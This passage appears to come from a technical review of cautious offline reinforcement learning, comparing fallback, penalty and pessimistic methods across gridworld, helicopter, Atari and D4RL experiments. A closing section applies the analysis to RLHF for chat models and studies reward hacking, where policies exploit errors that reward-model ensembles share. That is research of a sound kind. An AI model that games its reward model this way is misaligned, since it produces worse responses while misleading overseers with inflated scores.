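SPIBB's theory assumes that the baseline collected the data. To test SPIBB without this assumption, Laroche and colleagues kept the same baseline but collected data by choosing actions at random. SPIBB still did best, although it was not completely safe with 20 or fewer trajectories and a threshold of 10 or less. RaMDP no longer improved on ordinary learning, which was safe with 100 or more trajectories. This suggests that much of the need for caution in the first experiment arose because the baseline chose actions unevenly.

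### Random problems with better and worse baselines

A gridworld may happen to suit one method, so Laroche and colleagues also generated random problems. Each has four actions, and each action can lead to four different states. (The main text gives 50 states, the appendix 25.) They set the quality of the baseline with a number η:

ρ(π_b) = η ρ(π*) + (1 − η) ρ(random)

They then measured the new policy's gain as a share of the possible improvement:

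[ρ(π) − ρ(π_b)] / [ρ(π*) − ρ(π_b)]

A score of 0 matches the baseline and 1 is optimal. The loss represented by a negative score depends on η. At η = 0.9, the baseline falls short of optimal by a tenth of the distance between random and optimal behaviour, so a score of −0.5 is a loss of 5 per cent of that distance. At η = 0.1, the same score is a loss of 45 per cent.

With a poor baseline (η = 0.1), ordinary learning and RaMDP did best on both mean return and safety, while SPIBB was needlessly cautious on small datasets. With a strong baseline (η = 0.9), the methods' mean returns were fairly close, but SPIBB was the only one with an acceptable 1% CVaR, and even it became slightly unsafe if the threshold was too low. RaMDP was unsafe across a wide range of strong baselines and small datasets, much more clearly than in the gridworld.

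Nadjahi and colleagues ran a similar test that included Soft-SPIBB, which gives each state a budget ε for changing the policy. At η = 0.9, ordinary learning and RaMDP had the highest mean returns but were unsafe. Soft-SPIBB outperformed the original SPIBB on both measures. With ε = 2, its average over the worst 0.1 per cent of runs was at or above the baseline, except at η = 0.9 with fewer than 20 trajectories.

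Soft-SPIBB also worked over a wider range of settings than RaMDP. Once κ reached 0.0035, RaMDP's policies no longer headed for the goal. Soft-SPIBB's performance changed gradually with ε, and the best values lay between 0.5 and 2, depending on how much risk the user accepts. That fourfold range is still narrow for someone who has to choose ε without trials.

The penalty and fallback methods both used exact counts in these tests, so RaMDP's failures came from how it used the estimates or from its setting, not from an unreliable estimator.

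### The helicopter task

The helicopter task requires a neural network because its states are continuous positions and velocities. The helicopter receives a reward of up to 10 for leaving a square area close to its target corner. All cautious methods used the same distance-based pseudocounts.

With 10,000 logged steps or more, SPIBB beat the baseline on average at any threshold of at least 1. Its 10 per cent CVaR, the average over the worst tenth of runs, beat the baseline's only when the threshold was at least 8. In the tests by Nadjahi and colleagues, the best settings of SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB had a 10 per cent CVaR above the baseline's overall mean.

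RaMDP did badly here. Laroche and colleagues tried κ from 0.001 to 0.1, and it improved only slightly on ordinary deep Q-learning and stayed far below the baseline. Nadjahi and colleagues also found that it scored well below both fallback methods, and on smaller datasets its scores were too low to appear on their graph.

These CVaR figures are less certain than those for the gridworld. In Laroche and colleagues' procedure, the 300 runs for each setting come from 20 datasets with 15 training runs each, so the worst 30 runs may come from only a few unlucky datasets. Each policy's return is also estimated from 10,000 steps of testing, so even the fixed baseline has a 10 per cent CVaR below its mean.

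### Deep-SPIBB and a penalty with the same estimates

Brandfonbrener and colleagues made the most direct comparison using learned estimates. They built deep-SPIBB and a value penalty on the same deep Q-learning algorithm and gave both the same ensemble and the same estimate of the behaviour policy. They also made comparisons with BCQ, CQL and behaviour cloning, which imitates the data.

They first used two simple tasks. In Cartpole, the learner balances a pole for up to 1,000 steps and sees only a few measurements. In Catch, it moves a paddle for ten steps to catch a falling object and sees a small image. For each task they used five kinds of data, with ten datasets of each kind:

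- data from one policy of medium quality;
- a mixture from five such policies;
- random actions;
- half random actions and half a medium policy;
- half random actions and half an expert.

The generalised version of deep-SPIBB, which has separate budgets for training and deployment, beat the penalty on all ten combinations of task and data, and the version with one budget beat it on nine. Among all the methods, the generalised version came first on nine combinations. On the mixture of five policies in Catch, it came slightly behind BCQ and CQL.

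In Cartpole, where uncertainty is easier to estimate, deep-SPIBB far outperformed BCQ and CQL. In Catch, it roughly matched them, while the penalty did much worse.

The third test used Atari video games, with 1 per cent of the trajectories from a standard collection. Scores are relative to behaviour cloning, which scores 1. Deep-SPIBB scored between 2 and 4, and the penalty method never reached 1. Deep-SPIBB was generally slightly better than BCQ, but no better than CQL, which doesn't use an uncertainty estimate.

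Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that explicit uncertainty estimates are worth using when they are good, and that only deep-SPIBB is robust when they are bad. The order of results fits these conclusions, but the three tasks differ in more than the quality of the estimates. For example, Atari has more complex dynamics and much longer games than Catch. The researchers did not measure how wrong the ensemble was in any task.

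The helicopter experiments by Simão and colleagues also showed that a policy learned by behaviour cloning can be clearly worse than the behaviour policy it imitates, and 1 per cent of the Atari data is little to learn from. A score of two to four therefore does not establish that deep-SPIBB beat the policy that produced the data.

### What the ablations show

To find out which parts of deep-SPIBB matter, its developers changed them one at a time. On the Atari game Seaquest, they compared three uncertainty estimates:

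| Estimate | What it uses |
|---|---|
| û(s)/√π̂_b(a∣s) | The ensemble for states, the estimated behaviour policy for actions |
| 1/√π̂_b(a∣s) | The estimated behaviour policy only |
| û(s,a) | An ensemble for state-action pairs |

The first, which deep-SPIBB normally uses, did much better than the third. So did the second, although it ignores the ensemble. Brandfonbrener and colleagues infer that the state uncertainty either matters little in Seaquest or is estimated so poorly that it adds almost nothing.

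This weakens the claim of robustness to bad ensembles. If the ensemble contributes almost nothing, then on Seaquest deep-SPIBB mainly limits departures from common actions, much like BCQ. This also helps explain why deep-SPIBB's Atari results resemble those of BCQ and CQL. When the method had to rely on an ensemble for individual actions, its performance fell considerably.

The other ablation varied the training budget, ε_train, and the deployment budget, ε_eval, on Seaquest and Pong. A small ε_train with a larger ε_eval generally gave the best results, and with those settings the method is close to one-step learning. The best ε_eval was about the same for different values of ε_train, so a user could tune the two separately.

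A small ε_train helps most when the uncertainty estimates are too low in the wrong places. But a value penalty could also start from one-step values. The comparison did not include such a version, so part of the generalised method's lead may come from one-step learning rather than fallback.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Each Atari result comes from three training runs, which may be enough to establish a large difference in the mean but provide almost no evidence about rare failures. The Cartpole and Catch results use ten datasets of each kind and report the mean with its standard error, so they also provide little evidence about the worst cases.

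For each method, the researchers tried four caution settings, ran each trained policy for 50 episodes and reported the best setting. The comparison is therefore between tuned versions. It doesn't test the argument that a cautious user can always fall back on ε = 0, because nobody had to choose ε before seeing how the policies performed.

The Atari comparison may also have tested too few settings of the penalty. It used α values of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, but RaMDP's workable range in the gridworld spanned a factor of less than two. Tenfold steps could easily miss a range that narrow. If they did, the penalty's poor score would show that it is hard to tune, which is a disadvantage, but not that it fails at every setting.

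The researchers also removed much of the scale error by expressing α and ε relative to the mean uncertainty on a batch of training data. An ensemble whose estimates were all ten times too small would therefore have led to the same policies as a correctly scaled one. The remaining error is mostly ranking error, plus any scale error that differs between the training data and the states the new policy visits.

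The most serious problem concerns the penalty itself. It enters the training target only for state-action pairs in the data:

Q̂(s,a) ≈ r + γ Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) Q̂(s′,a′) − α û(s,a), for logged (s,a)

Suppose a fourth drug, D, never appears in the records, and its estimated value starts at 0.5. If each drug's value is stored separately, training never changes D's, however uncertain it is. Without a penalty, drug B has the highest estimated value, 0.7, if we ignore drug C. Setting α = 5 makes the learner more cautious and lowers the values of A and B to 0.42 and 0.34, so it switches to D, which nobody has tried.

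In a neural network, lowering the value of one action usually affects others too, so the effect may be smaller. Other penalties have less of this problem. Pessimistic value iteration subtracts the penalty for every possible action, and MOPO subtracts it for the actions that the policy takes in its learned model. The ensembles of Ghasemipour and colleagues lower the value of whichever action the policy chooses next. Deep-SPIBB checks the uncertainty of every action when it updates the policy, so the comparison may show the benefit of checking untried actions as much as the benefit of falling back.

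Poor uncertainty estimates cannot be the only reason why penalties do worse in these comparisons. Brandfonbrener and colleagues write that RaMDP had matched Soft-SPIBB in earlier work when the estimates were good and the setting was finely tuned, and they count geometric distance as a good estimate. Yet in the earlier helicopter tests by Nadjahi and colleagues, RaMDP did far worse than Soft-SPIBB with geometric distance.

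Laroche and Tachet des Combes co-wrote all three papers, so this evidence for fallback comes mostly from researchers who developed it. The results are consistent across many problems, and the tests with exact counts are hard to dispute. Fallback's advantage with learned estimates is less certain, because the comparison left out stronger penalty methods.

### ATAC over a range of settings

ATAC has no uncertainty estimate to degrade, so its robustness has to be judged by varying its caution setting, β. Cheng and colleagues tested it on D4RL with β = 0 and nine values from 1/256 to 256, with ten training runs for each.

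On data for the hopping robot, ATAC beat the behaviour policy at almost every setting except very large ones. On one of these datasets, it worked well at settings from about 0.01 to 10, a factor of 1,000. Absolute pessimism worked only in a narrow range.

These graphs show the best of nine versions saved during each training run, which the researchers identified by online trials. A user who cannot run trials would not know which version to deploy. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report results for the policies throughout training, at all settings, using the score

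[ρ(π) − ρ(π_b)] / |ρ(π_b)|

A score of 0 matches the behaviour policy, and if returns are positive, −1 means that the new policy earns nothing. The table gives percentiles for six of the 24 datasets:

| Dataset | 10th | 30th | 50th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, medium policy | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Hopper, medium policy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Hopper, policy still learning | −1.0 | −0.9 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
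| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Robot hand with hammer, expert | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| Robot hand with pen, human | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |

On the first two datasets, at least 90 per cent of the policies beat the behaviour policy. On the third, the typical policy earned more than six times as much as the behaviour policy, but almost a third of the policies lost nearly everything.

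Excluding the eight datasets based on human demonstrations, where ATAC's assumptions probably fail, the median was above zero on 11 of the remaining 16. Cheng and colleagues write that on the others, more than 60 per cent of the policies kept at least 80 per cent of the behaviour policy's return. But their own percentiles for the expert hammer data show that only about 40 per cent did.

The figures combine bad settings, unlucky runs and unfinished training, so they don't fairly measure what a careful user would get. They do show that the guarantee for every β does not fully carry over to neural networks. All ten runs for a given β learn from the same dataset, so the spread doesn't show how results would vary across datasets.

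The best-performing value of β may also be close to values that perform badly. For most of the hopping and walking robot datasets, the researchers used online trials to select β = 64, the second-highest value they tried. Anyone who follows their advice to raise β until performance drops will have to deploy at least one policy with β above the best value, and that policy could perform much worse.

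### The missing test

None of these experiments varies the quality of the uncertainty estimates while holding everything else constant. A direct test could start with a small problem in which exact counts give good estimates:

1. Tune α for a penalty and ε for a fallback method with the correct estimates, then keep both fixed.
2. To create scale errors, multiply all the estimates by the same factor, from perhaps 0.1 to 10.
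3. To create ranking errors, keep the same set of values but exchange them between a growing share of state-action pairs. One version would choose the pairs at random, and another would give the lowest uncertainties to the most overestimated actions.
4. Train on many new datasets at each level of error, and plot the mean return and the CVaR against it.

Existing experiments already provide much of the evidence on robustness to scale errors, because varying the caution setting is equivalent to multiplying all the uncertainty estimates by a constant. In the gridworld, RaMDP at κ = 0.003 would have failed if its estimates had been a third too small or a third too large. Soft-SPIBB tolerated a wider range in the random problems.

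No published study appears to introduce known ranking errors into uncertainty estimates and compare penalties with fallback at fixed settings. The closest, *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025), corrupts the data instead, adding random errors to a known share of the observations in a HalfCheetah dataset. As that share rose from 20 to 50 per cent, the score of implicit Q-learning fell from 28.2 to 15.2. A training method that favours solutions less sensitive to small changes in the network's parameters slowed the decline. At 40 per cent, the score was 23.7 with this method and 18.2 without it.

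Corrupted data affect the learned values as well as any uncertainty estimates, and implicit Q-learning has no explicit uncertainty estimate. The experiment can therefore serve as a template for the graph, but it provides no evidence about penalties or fallback.

The result of the missing test is hard to predict. In the earlier example with three drugs, fallback with ε = 0.05 also lost most of its return when drug C looked well known, so at a fixed setting it might do little better than a penalty. Lu and colleagues' rank correlations for ensemble penalties would show which part of the graph matters in practice.

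## What robustness costs when the estimates are good

A method that limits the damage from bad uncertainty estimates may lose some performance when the estimates are good. The simplest way to measure this loss is to compare how close each method comes to the best policy on a small problem where counts give reliable uncertainty estimates.

### Exact counts and growing datasets

Buckman and colleagues compared four methods in a grid of 64 squares with four possible moves and random rewards: imitation, ordinary learning without caution, a value penalty based on counts, and a proximal method, which penalises departures from the logged behaviour equally regardless of how many records there are. They averaged each result over 1,000 repetitions.

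One experiment fixed the dataset at 2,000 steps and varied the policy that collected it from random to optimal. The count-based penalty did best overall. The proximal method did slightly better than imitation, which did only as well as the policy it copied. Ordinary learning did badly when the data came from a policy that rarely varied its actions.

The other experiment varied the amount of data from 1 to 200,000 steps, all collected by a policy that acted optimally half the time and randomly otherwise. With more data, the count-based penalty and ordinary learning both approached the optimum, but the proximal method did not.

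A formula that Buckman and colleagues derive for the proximal method's best response in a single state explains why. If the penalty has weight w, the method moves probability to the best action only from actions whose values are more than w lower. All other actions keep their logged probability. Suppose the value estimates in the three-drug example are now correct (0.6 for drug A, 0.7 for B and 0 for C) and w = 0.15. The method moves drug C's patients to drug B, but 80 per cent of patients still receive drug A because it is only 0.1 worse than B. The resulting policy earns 0.62 whether there are a thousand records or a billion, while a policy learned using a count-based penalty with α = 1 earns 0.70 with a thousand.

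For neural networks, Buckman and colleagues tested only the proximal method, on four simplified Atari games with 500,000 logged steps each. It copied near-optimal behaviour well and improved somewhat on more random behaviour. In Freeway, however, it barely beat imitation, even though ordinary learning was close to optimal when the data were moderately random. They ran only three trials and tuned the method on a different game, so a smaller penalty might have done better in Freeway.

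One remedy is to reduce the penalty as the dataset grows, but Buckman and colleagues argue that a principled schedule would require an uncertainty estimate, in which case one might as well use a value penalty.

This reply is less convincing against count-based fallback, which they also class as proximal. Soft-SPIBB already uses uncertainty estimates, so its constraint relaxes as counts rise. With a budget of ε = 0.05 and correct values, it earns 0.663 on the three drugs with 1,000 records. With 4,000 records in the same proportions, every uncertainty halves, so the budget allows all patients to be moved to drug B and the policy earns 0.70. The original SPIBB behaves similarly, because every action the physicians sometimes choose eventually passes the threshold. So neither method has to stay below the optimum as data accumulate, unless the physicians never take the best action.

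The problem can return when the uncertainty estimates are learned. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared deep-SPIBB with a value penalty, they divided the estimates by their mean to remove errors of scale. This also cancels the effect of more data. If four times as many records halve every estimate, they halve the mean too, and the constraint or penalty stays as strict as before. A user who normalises this way has to loosen the setting by hand as the dataset grows.

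### How the baseline sets the price

On a small dataset, how much a learner loses by falling back depends mostly on the policy it falls back to. Suppose physicians choose among the three drugs at random, and there are five records of each. Their patients recover 43 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 20 records, SPIBB copies the physicians exactly. An ordinary learner picks the drug with the best observed average, which is almost certain to be A or B, because drug C never works. Its patients therefore recover at least 60 per cent of the time, which is at least 17 percentage points more often than under SPIBB.

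Now suppose the physicians give drug B to 98 per cent of patients and each of the others to 1 per cent, and there are 1,000 records. The physicians earn 0.692, and SPIBB again copies them. It can lose at most 0.008 by doing so. The ordinary learner has only ten records of drug A, whose observed average beats drug B's by luck about 27 per cent of the time. It earns about 0.673 on average, less than the physicians.

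So falling back on a poor baseline gives up a lot of performance, while falling back on a good one is useful and gives up almost none. Laroche and colleagues found the same pattern in their random problems. Unfortunately, users often don't know enough about the baseline's quality to make this choice. The average return in the log shows how well the baseline did, but not how much better another policy could do.

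Penalties also tend to lower scores more when the data come from poor policies. When Ni and colleagues added a penalty to NEUBAY, their method without built-in pessimism, large penalty weights clearly lowered the score on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets and hardly affected scores on datasets that included expert data. But on random data for the hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 24.5 to 48.2. And in four mazes, a weight of only 0.04 lowered the average score from 43.2 to 5.0, although most of these datasets were not low-quality by the researchers' own classification. Their uncertainty estimates came from an ensemble, so some of these losses may reflect bad estimates rather than the effect of caution when estimates are good.

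### Methods that fail with a perfect model

Better estimates can make a method worse. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model of the environment with the true one and left everything else unchanged. The true model makes no errors, so its uncertainty is zero and every penalty based on that uncertainty disappears, which makes MOPO, MOReL and similar methods the same algorithm.

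The table shows D4RL scores for this algorithm and for RAVL, the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose. The scores with a learned model come from MOBILE, one of the best penalty methods at the time. "Mixed" data come from a policy that was still learning.

| Dataset | Penalty, learned model | Penalty, true model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
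| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

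With the true model, the penalty methods' average score fell from 96.7 to 38.5. They lost more than 80 per cent of their score on five of the nine datasets and between 20 and 35 per cent on two more. Their scores on the medium and mixed HalfCheetah datasets hardly changed. In a separate test on Walker2d, Sims and colleagues blended the learned model's predictions with the true outcomes, and MOPO failed as the blend became more accurate.

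This happens because these methods use the model to simulate only short trajectories of k steps, each starting from a logged state. The short length keeps prediction errors from accumulating, but it means some states can appear only at the end of a trajectory. Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it in exactly k steps but no policy can reach it sooner.

Suppose an agent moves one square at a time along a corridor of numbered squares, the data cover squares 1 to 5, and simulated trajectories last three steps. Starting from square 5, the agent can reach square 8 only on the third step, when the simulation stops. It never acts from square 8, so training never corrects that square's value, but the value still enters the training target for square 7. If the network starts with a value of 10 for square 8, and γ = 0.9, moving right looks worth 9 from square 7,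 8.1 from square 6 and 7.3 from square 5. The agent then moves towards square 8 even if the only reward is at square 1.

A perfect model doesn't help, because it predicts every move correctly and the error is in the value. In a neural network the error can also grow without limit, since raising the value of square 7 tends to raise that of square 8, which raises the next target again. Sims and colleagues found that the values their networks learned on Walker2d would have required simulated rewards of about 100 million per step. The actual rewards stayed below 10.

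The researchers tested the explanation in a small two-dimensional task with known movements. With trajectories of 10 steps instead of the full 30, values exploded and the rewards had no effect on the policy. The problem disappeared when they inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 per cent of the states in training.

Model uncertainty usually makes the problem of edge-of-reach states hard to see. These states tend to lie far from the data, where learned models also disagree, so a penalty for disagreement keeps the policy away from them. Sims and colleagues argue that this side effect is the main reason penalties work on D4RL. If so, the rank correlations Lu and colleagues measured between penalties and model error are only an indirect guide to how useful a penalty is.

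RAVL uses the disagreement of value networks instead. For each network in an ensemble, the training target is

y = r + γ min_i Q_i(s′,a′)

Networks tend to disagree about states they never train on, so the minimum of their estimates is low there, whether or not the model is accurate. RAVL averaged 93.8 with learned models and 96.0 with the true one. But it still depends on an ensemble whose networks all share the same target, which Ghasemipour and colleagues showed can turn a penalty into a bonus. Sims and colleagues caution that D4RL's learned models are unusually accurate, and that harder tasks may also need a penalty for model error.

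Another remedy is to run long simulations and stop them only when the models disagree too much, as NEUBAY does. As the models improve, its simulations should therefore get longer and edge-of-reach states rarer, the opposite of what happens with a fixed simulation length k.

The penalty methods had in effect relied on their models being imperfect. An experiment that only worsened the uncertainty estimates would not have revealed this. Tests of robustness should therefore also improve the estimates step by step, up to the true model if a simulator provides it.

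### Limits on a method that adapts to everything

Ideally, a single method would make full use of good uncertainty estimates and stop relying on them when they are bad. Theoretical results suggest that no method can do this perfectly, and that part of the difficulty remains even when the uncertainty is known exactly.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study a single choice among k options, where option i has n_i records and an observed average μ̂_i. They consider every rule that picks the option with the highest

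μ̂_i + α/√n_i

A rule with a negative α is pessimistic, one with α at zero is neutral, and one with a positive α is optimistic. All these rules provably have nearly the same worst-case loss, as long as α is not too far from zero. The worst case depends on the option with the fewest records, and if that option might be either the best or the worst, no rule can reliably determine which.

In particular cases the rules differ greatly. If the data cover some good options well and no bad ones, a pessimistic rule picks a good option and an optimistic rule picks an untried bad one. The results are reversed if the data cover all the bad options and none of the good ones, but this is rarer. When Xiao and colleagues simulated problems with two options, each rule did better half the time. As the number of options grew, the pessimistic rule soon did better almost always, provided that the well-covered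 options were selected at random. Real decision-makers do not select at random, but if they favour good options, the pessimistic rule has a further advantage.

Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule does nearly as well in every problem as the best rule for that problem. Their proof uses two problems with two options each, in which the better option is different but the data can look the same. A rule that leans towards the first option almost never errs in the problem where that option is better, but errs more often in the other. Every rule has a loss in at least one of the two problems that is many times that of a rule leaning towards the better option there, and this ratio grows without limit as data accumulate.

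The result concerns ratios of losses, which can be large even when the losses are tiny. With enough data for every option, the losses do become tiny. Xiao and colleagues also show that pessimism is nearly optimal by a different standard, which compares the loss with the difficulty of predicting the best option's value. That standard suits someone who would accept a larger loss when the log contains little information about the best option. A later survey, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), still treats it as an open question whether pessimism is better in every kind of problem.

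When the quality of the uncertainty estimates is itself unknown, there is a further obstacle. Lee, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization*, ask whether an algorithm can choose among several sets of features for predicting rewards. Each set also implies its own uncertainty estimates. If a model uses only a patient's age, it has seen many similar patients and will report little uncertainty, which is misleading if recovery depends on much else. For feature set j, the loss compared with some other policy is at most about

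a_j + √(d_j/n) g_j

where a_j is the error that remains even with unlimited data, d_j the number of features and n the number of records. The last factor, g_j, measures how poorly the data cover the other policy's choices, as described by those features.

Lee and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always come close to the smallest of these bounds without knowing which set achieves it, even if each set contains all the features of the previous one. In ordinary prediction, held-out data can be used to choose the set, but here they come from the behaviour policy and may contain little information about the actions that matter.

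The task becomes feasible if one can ignore any one of the three quantities. For instance, if every feature set can represent the true rewards, the algorithm can compute a lower bound for each action under each set and choose the action with the highest bound. This is safe because all the bounds are valid.

If one of the lower bounds is invalid because it is too high, the rule of taking the highest bound for each action favors it. In the original three-drug example, where the estimated value of drug C was 0.9, correct uncertainties give drug B the highest lower bound, 0.63. If a second estimator wrongly treats C as well studied, C gets a bound of 0.88 and is chosen. Using the lowest bound for each action instead would prevent this, but then the most pessimistic estimator would always determine the bound, and better estimates would go unused.

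### Setting the caution level after deployment

These limits apply when the log is the only source of information. If the policy receives feedback after deployment, its level of caution doesn't have to be fixed in advance. The adaptive policies of Ghosh and colleagues base their actions on what has happened since deployment, while other methods adjust the caution setting itself.

Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, study repeated choices among a finite set of options, starting from logged data. Pessimism is better for a short deployment, because there is no time to benefit from exploration. If two options have 9,900 and 100 records, the possible first-round loss relative to the logged policy is about 0.01 for a pessimistic rule and 0.1 for an optimistic one, ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a long deployment, the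 optimistic rule does better because it eventually finds the best option, which the pessimistic rule may never try.

Their algorithm switches between the two by means of an exploration budget:

1. At the start, set a floor slightly below the highest lower bound of any option. The distance is αβ, where β measures how uncertain the logged policy's value is, and α is chosen by the user.
2. In every round, add up how far the optimistic choices, including the one now under consideration, are guaranteed to lie above or below the floor. Add αβ for each past pessimistic choice and each remaining round.
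3. If the total is positive, make the optimistic choice. Otherwise make the pessimistic one.

The user must choose α, which sets how much extra loss per round they will accept for the sake of learning. At α = 0 the algorithm is always pessimistic, and values between 0.1 and 1 worked best in the experiments. When the length of the deployment is known, the total loss compared with the logged policy after t rounds is, with high probability, at most t(1 + α)β. The bound on the loss compared with the best option is roughly the optimistic rule's bound plus a term proportional to 1/(αβ).

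The guarantee requires valid bounds, which counts provide in this setting. With learned estimates, the algorithm could be fragile because it keeps each option's highest lower bound so far. If drug C mistakenly started with a lower bound of 0.88, no number of failures would reduce it, and the pessimistic choice would be drug C in every round. Sentenac and colleagues expect their idea to extend to more complex problems, but that would require a way to discard a bound that later results contradict.

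For problems with many steps, *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains one value function that takes the desired confidence level as an input. During deployment, the policy adjusts this level based on what it has observed. The method outperformed earlier conservative algorithms on several tasks with discrete actions.

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents HiP3, a method that treats high predicted return and low model uncertainty as separate goals and trains a range of policies that balance them differently. After deployment, an algorithm chooses one of the most promising policies at every step, based on the current state, and continues to train it on the results.

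Training with several penalty weights could miss useful compromises. Suppose one policy scores 1 for return and 0 for certainty, a second scores 0 for return and 1 for certainty, and a third scores 0.4 for both. The third policy's weighted average is always 0.4, while one of the others always reaches at least 0.5. No penalty weight would select the third policy, although neither of the others beats it on both goals. HiP3 can find such policies because it searches for policies with a given ratio between the two scores.

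In the experiments that motivated HiP3, the most pessimistic policy got the most reward when the task after deployment was the same as in the data, but the most optimistic policy did best when the researchers changed the task's dynamics and rewards. The choice of how pessimistic to be may therefore have to wait until deployment. The researchers found the same reversal in four further settings with different tasks and data quality, and HiP3 had the best average performance on both unchanged and changed tasks.

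Choosing a policy online also exposes people to the policies that turn out badly. HiP3 starts from a range that may include very optimistic policies, and its selection rule is designed to try those about which little is known. Even its most pessimistic policy is not a reliable fallback, because it favors low estimated uncertainty and so can fail in the same way as a value penalty with a very large α. A hospital that wanted a safe option in the pool would have to add the physicians' own policy, and limit how many patients were treated under the other policies before their results were known.

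## Language models trained on logged preferences

Developers often train chat assistants on stored comparisons, in which a person saw two responses to the same prompt and chose the better one. This is also offline policy learning, and training again favours responses that the learned values overrate. Most of the argument about uncertainty applies here too, but falling back on the old policy is less attractive, and the results are harder to measure.

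### How the parts correspond

The prompt x is the state and the whole response y is the action. Each response counts as one decision, so errors don't spread backwards through a recursion. The reference model π_ref, usually a language model already trained on example responses, serves as the behaviour policy. In the simplest theory, it also generated the responses that people compared.

A reward model r̂ supplies the values. It is a network trained on the comparisons, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers y to y′ with probability σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). A reward difference of 1 means a preference 73 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then looks for the policy that maximises

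E_π[ r̂(x,y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref), with KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The KL divergence is zero when π copies the reference model, and a large enough β forces it to do so. The KL penalty is therefore a form of fallback. (In ATAC, a larger β meant less caution; here it means more.)

The value penalty also has a counterpart for language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical review, writes it as r̂(x,y) − λs(x,y), where s is an uncertainty score, usually the disagreement among several reward models.

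Fallback has an advantage with language models because the developer has the reference model and can compute its probabilities exactly. This avoids the imitation errors that hurt the helicopter policies.

### Reward models that make the same mistakes

Reward overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, occurs when the reward model's score rises during training while the real quality of the responses falls. An ensemble of reward models should help if its members make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 25 reward models for each task and model size, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons but gave different scores to the responses of policies trained against one of them.

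When an ensemble of reward models picked the best of many sampled summaries, its picks beat the reference model's summaries 90 per cent of the time if the members came from separate pretraining runs, and 87.3 per cent if they shared one. A single reward model's picks won 85.3 per cent of the time. But all members of the ensemble shared some errors. About 8 per cent of the responses in the assistant data were lists, but after training against the ensemble about half were, and summaries doubled in length. The members all scored these changes as improvements, much as value networks can all give similar wrong estimates.

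Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their average usually did no better than using the average alone. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging out individual errors, and little from the uncertainty estimate.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that disagreement between models cannot reveal an error they all share. Each model's score is the true quality of a response plus an error. If the true quality were higher by any amount and every model's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would not change, so nothing computed from them can distinguish the two cases.

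They also calculate how many independent models an ensemble is worth. If J models have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, the answer is

J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

In the tests, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation ρ of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones.

In another test, five models were used to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. About 37 per cent of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Choosing by the models' plain average score found a correct answer for 12 problems, and penalising disagreement between the models found one for 13. Using five models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points on average. The small model that wrote the answers was right only 3 per cent of the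 time, so the test is weak evidence about stronger systems.

Even without shared errors, small ensembles measure uncertainty crudely. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the average, the minimum and the average minus a multiple of the variance are all versions of one pessimistic formula:

r̃ = −β log E[ e^(−r/β) ]

The expectation is over the possible rewards for a response. If these are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β). This removes one tuning parameter, but only if σ² is right, and a variance estimated from five models is typically off by about 71 per cent.

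*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal calibration instead of an ensemble, but training moves the policy away from the held-out data its guarantee depends on.

### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty charges too little for responses that the reference model almost never gives. One of their examples has four possible responses to a single prompt. With 1,000 comparisons, the numbers are:

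| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |
| Common and bad | 0.499 | 0 | 0 |

There is a 14 per cent chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The data then don't show which of them is good, and here the reward model's estimate is wrong. The reference model scores 0.25, and a cautious learner should reach nearly 0.5 by always giving the safe response.

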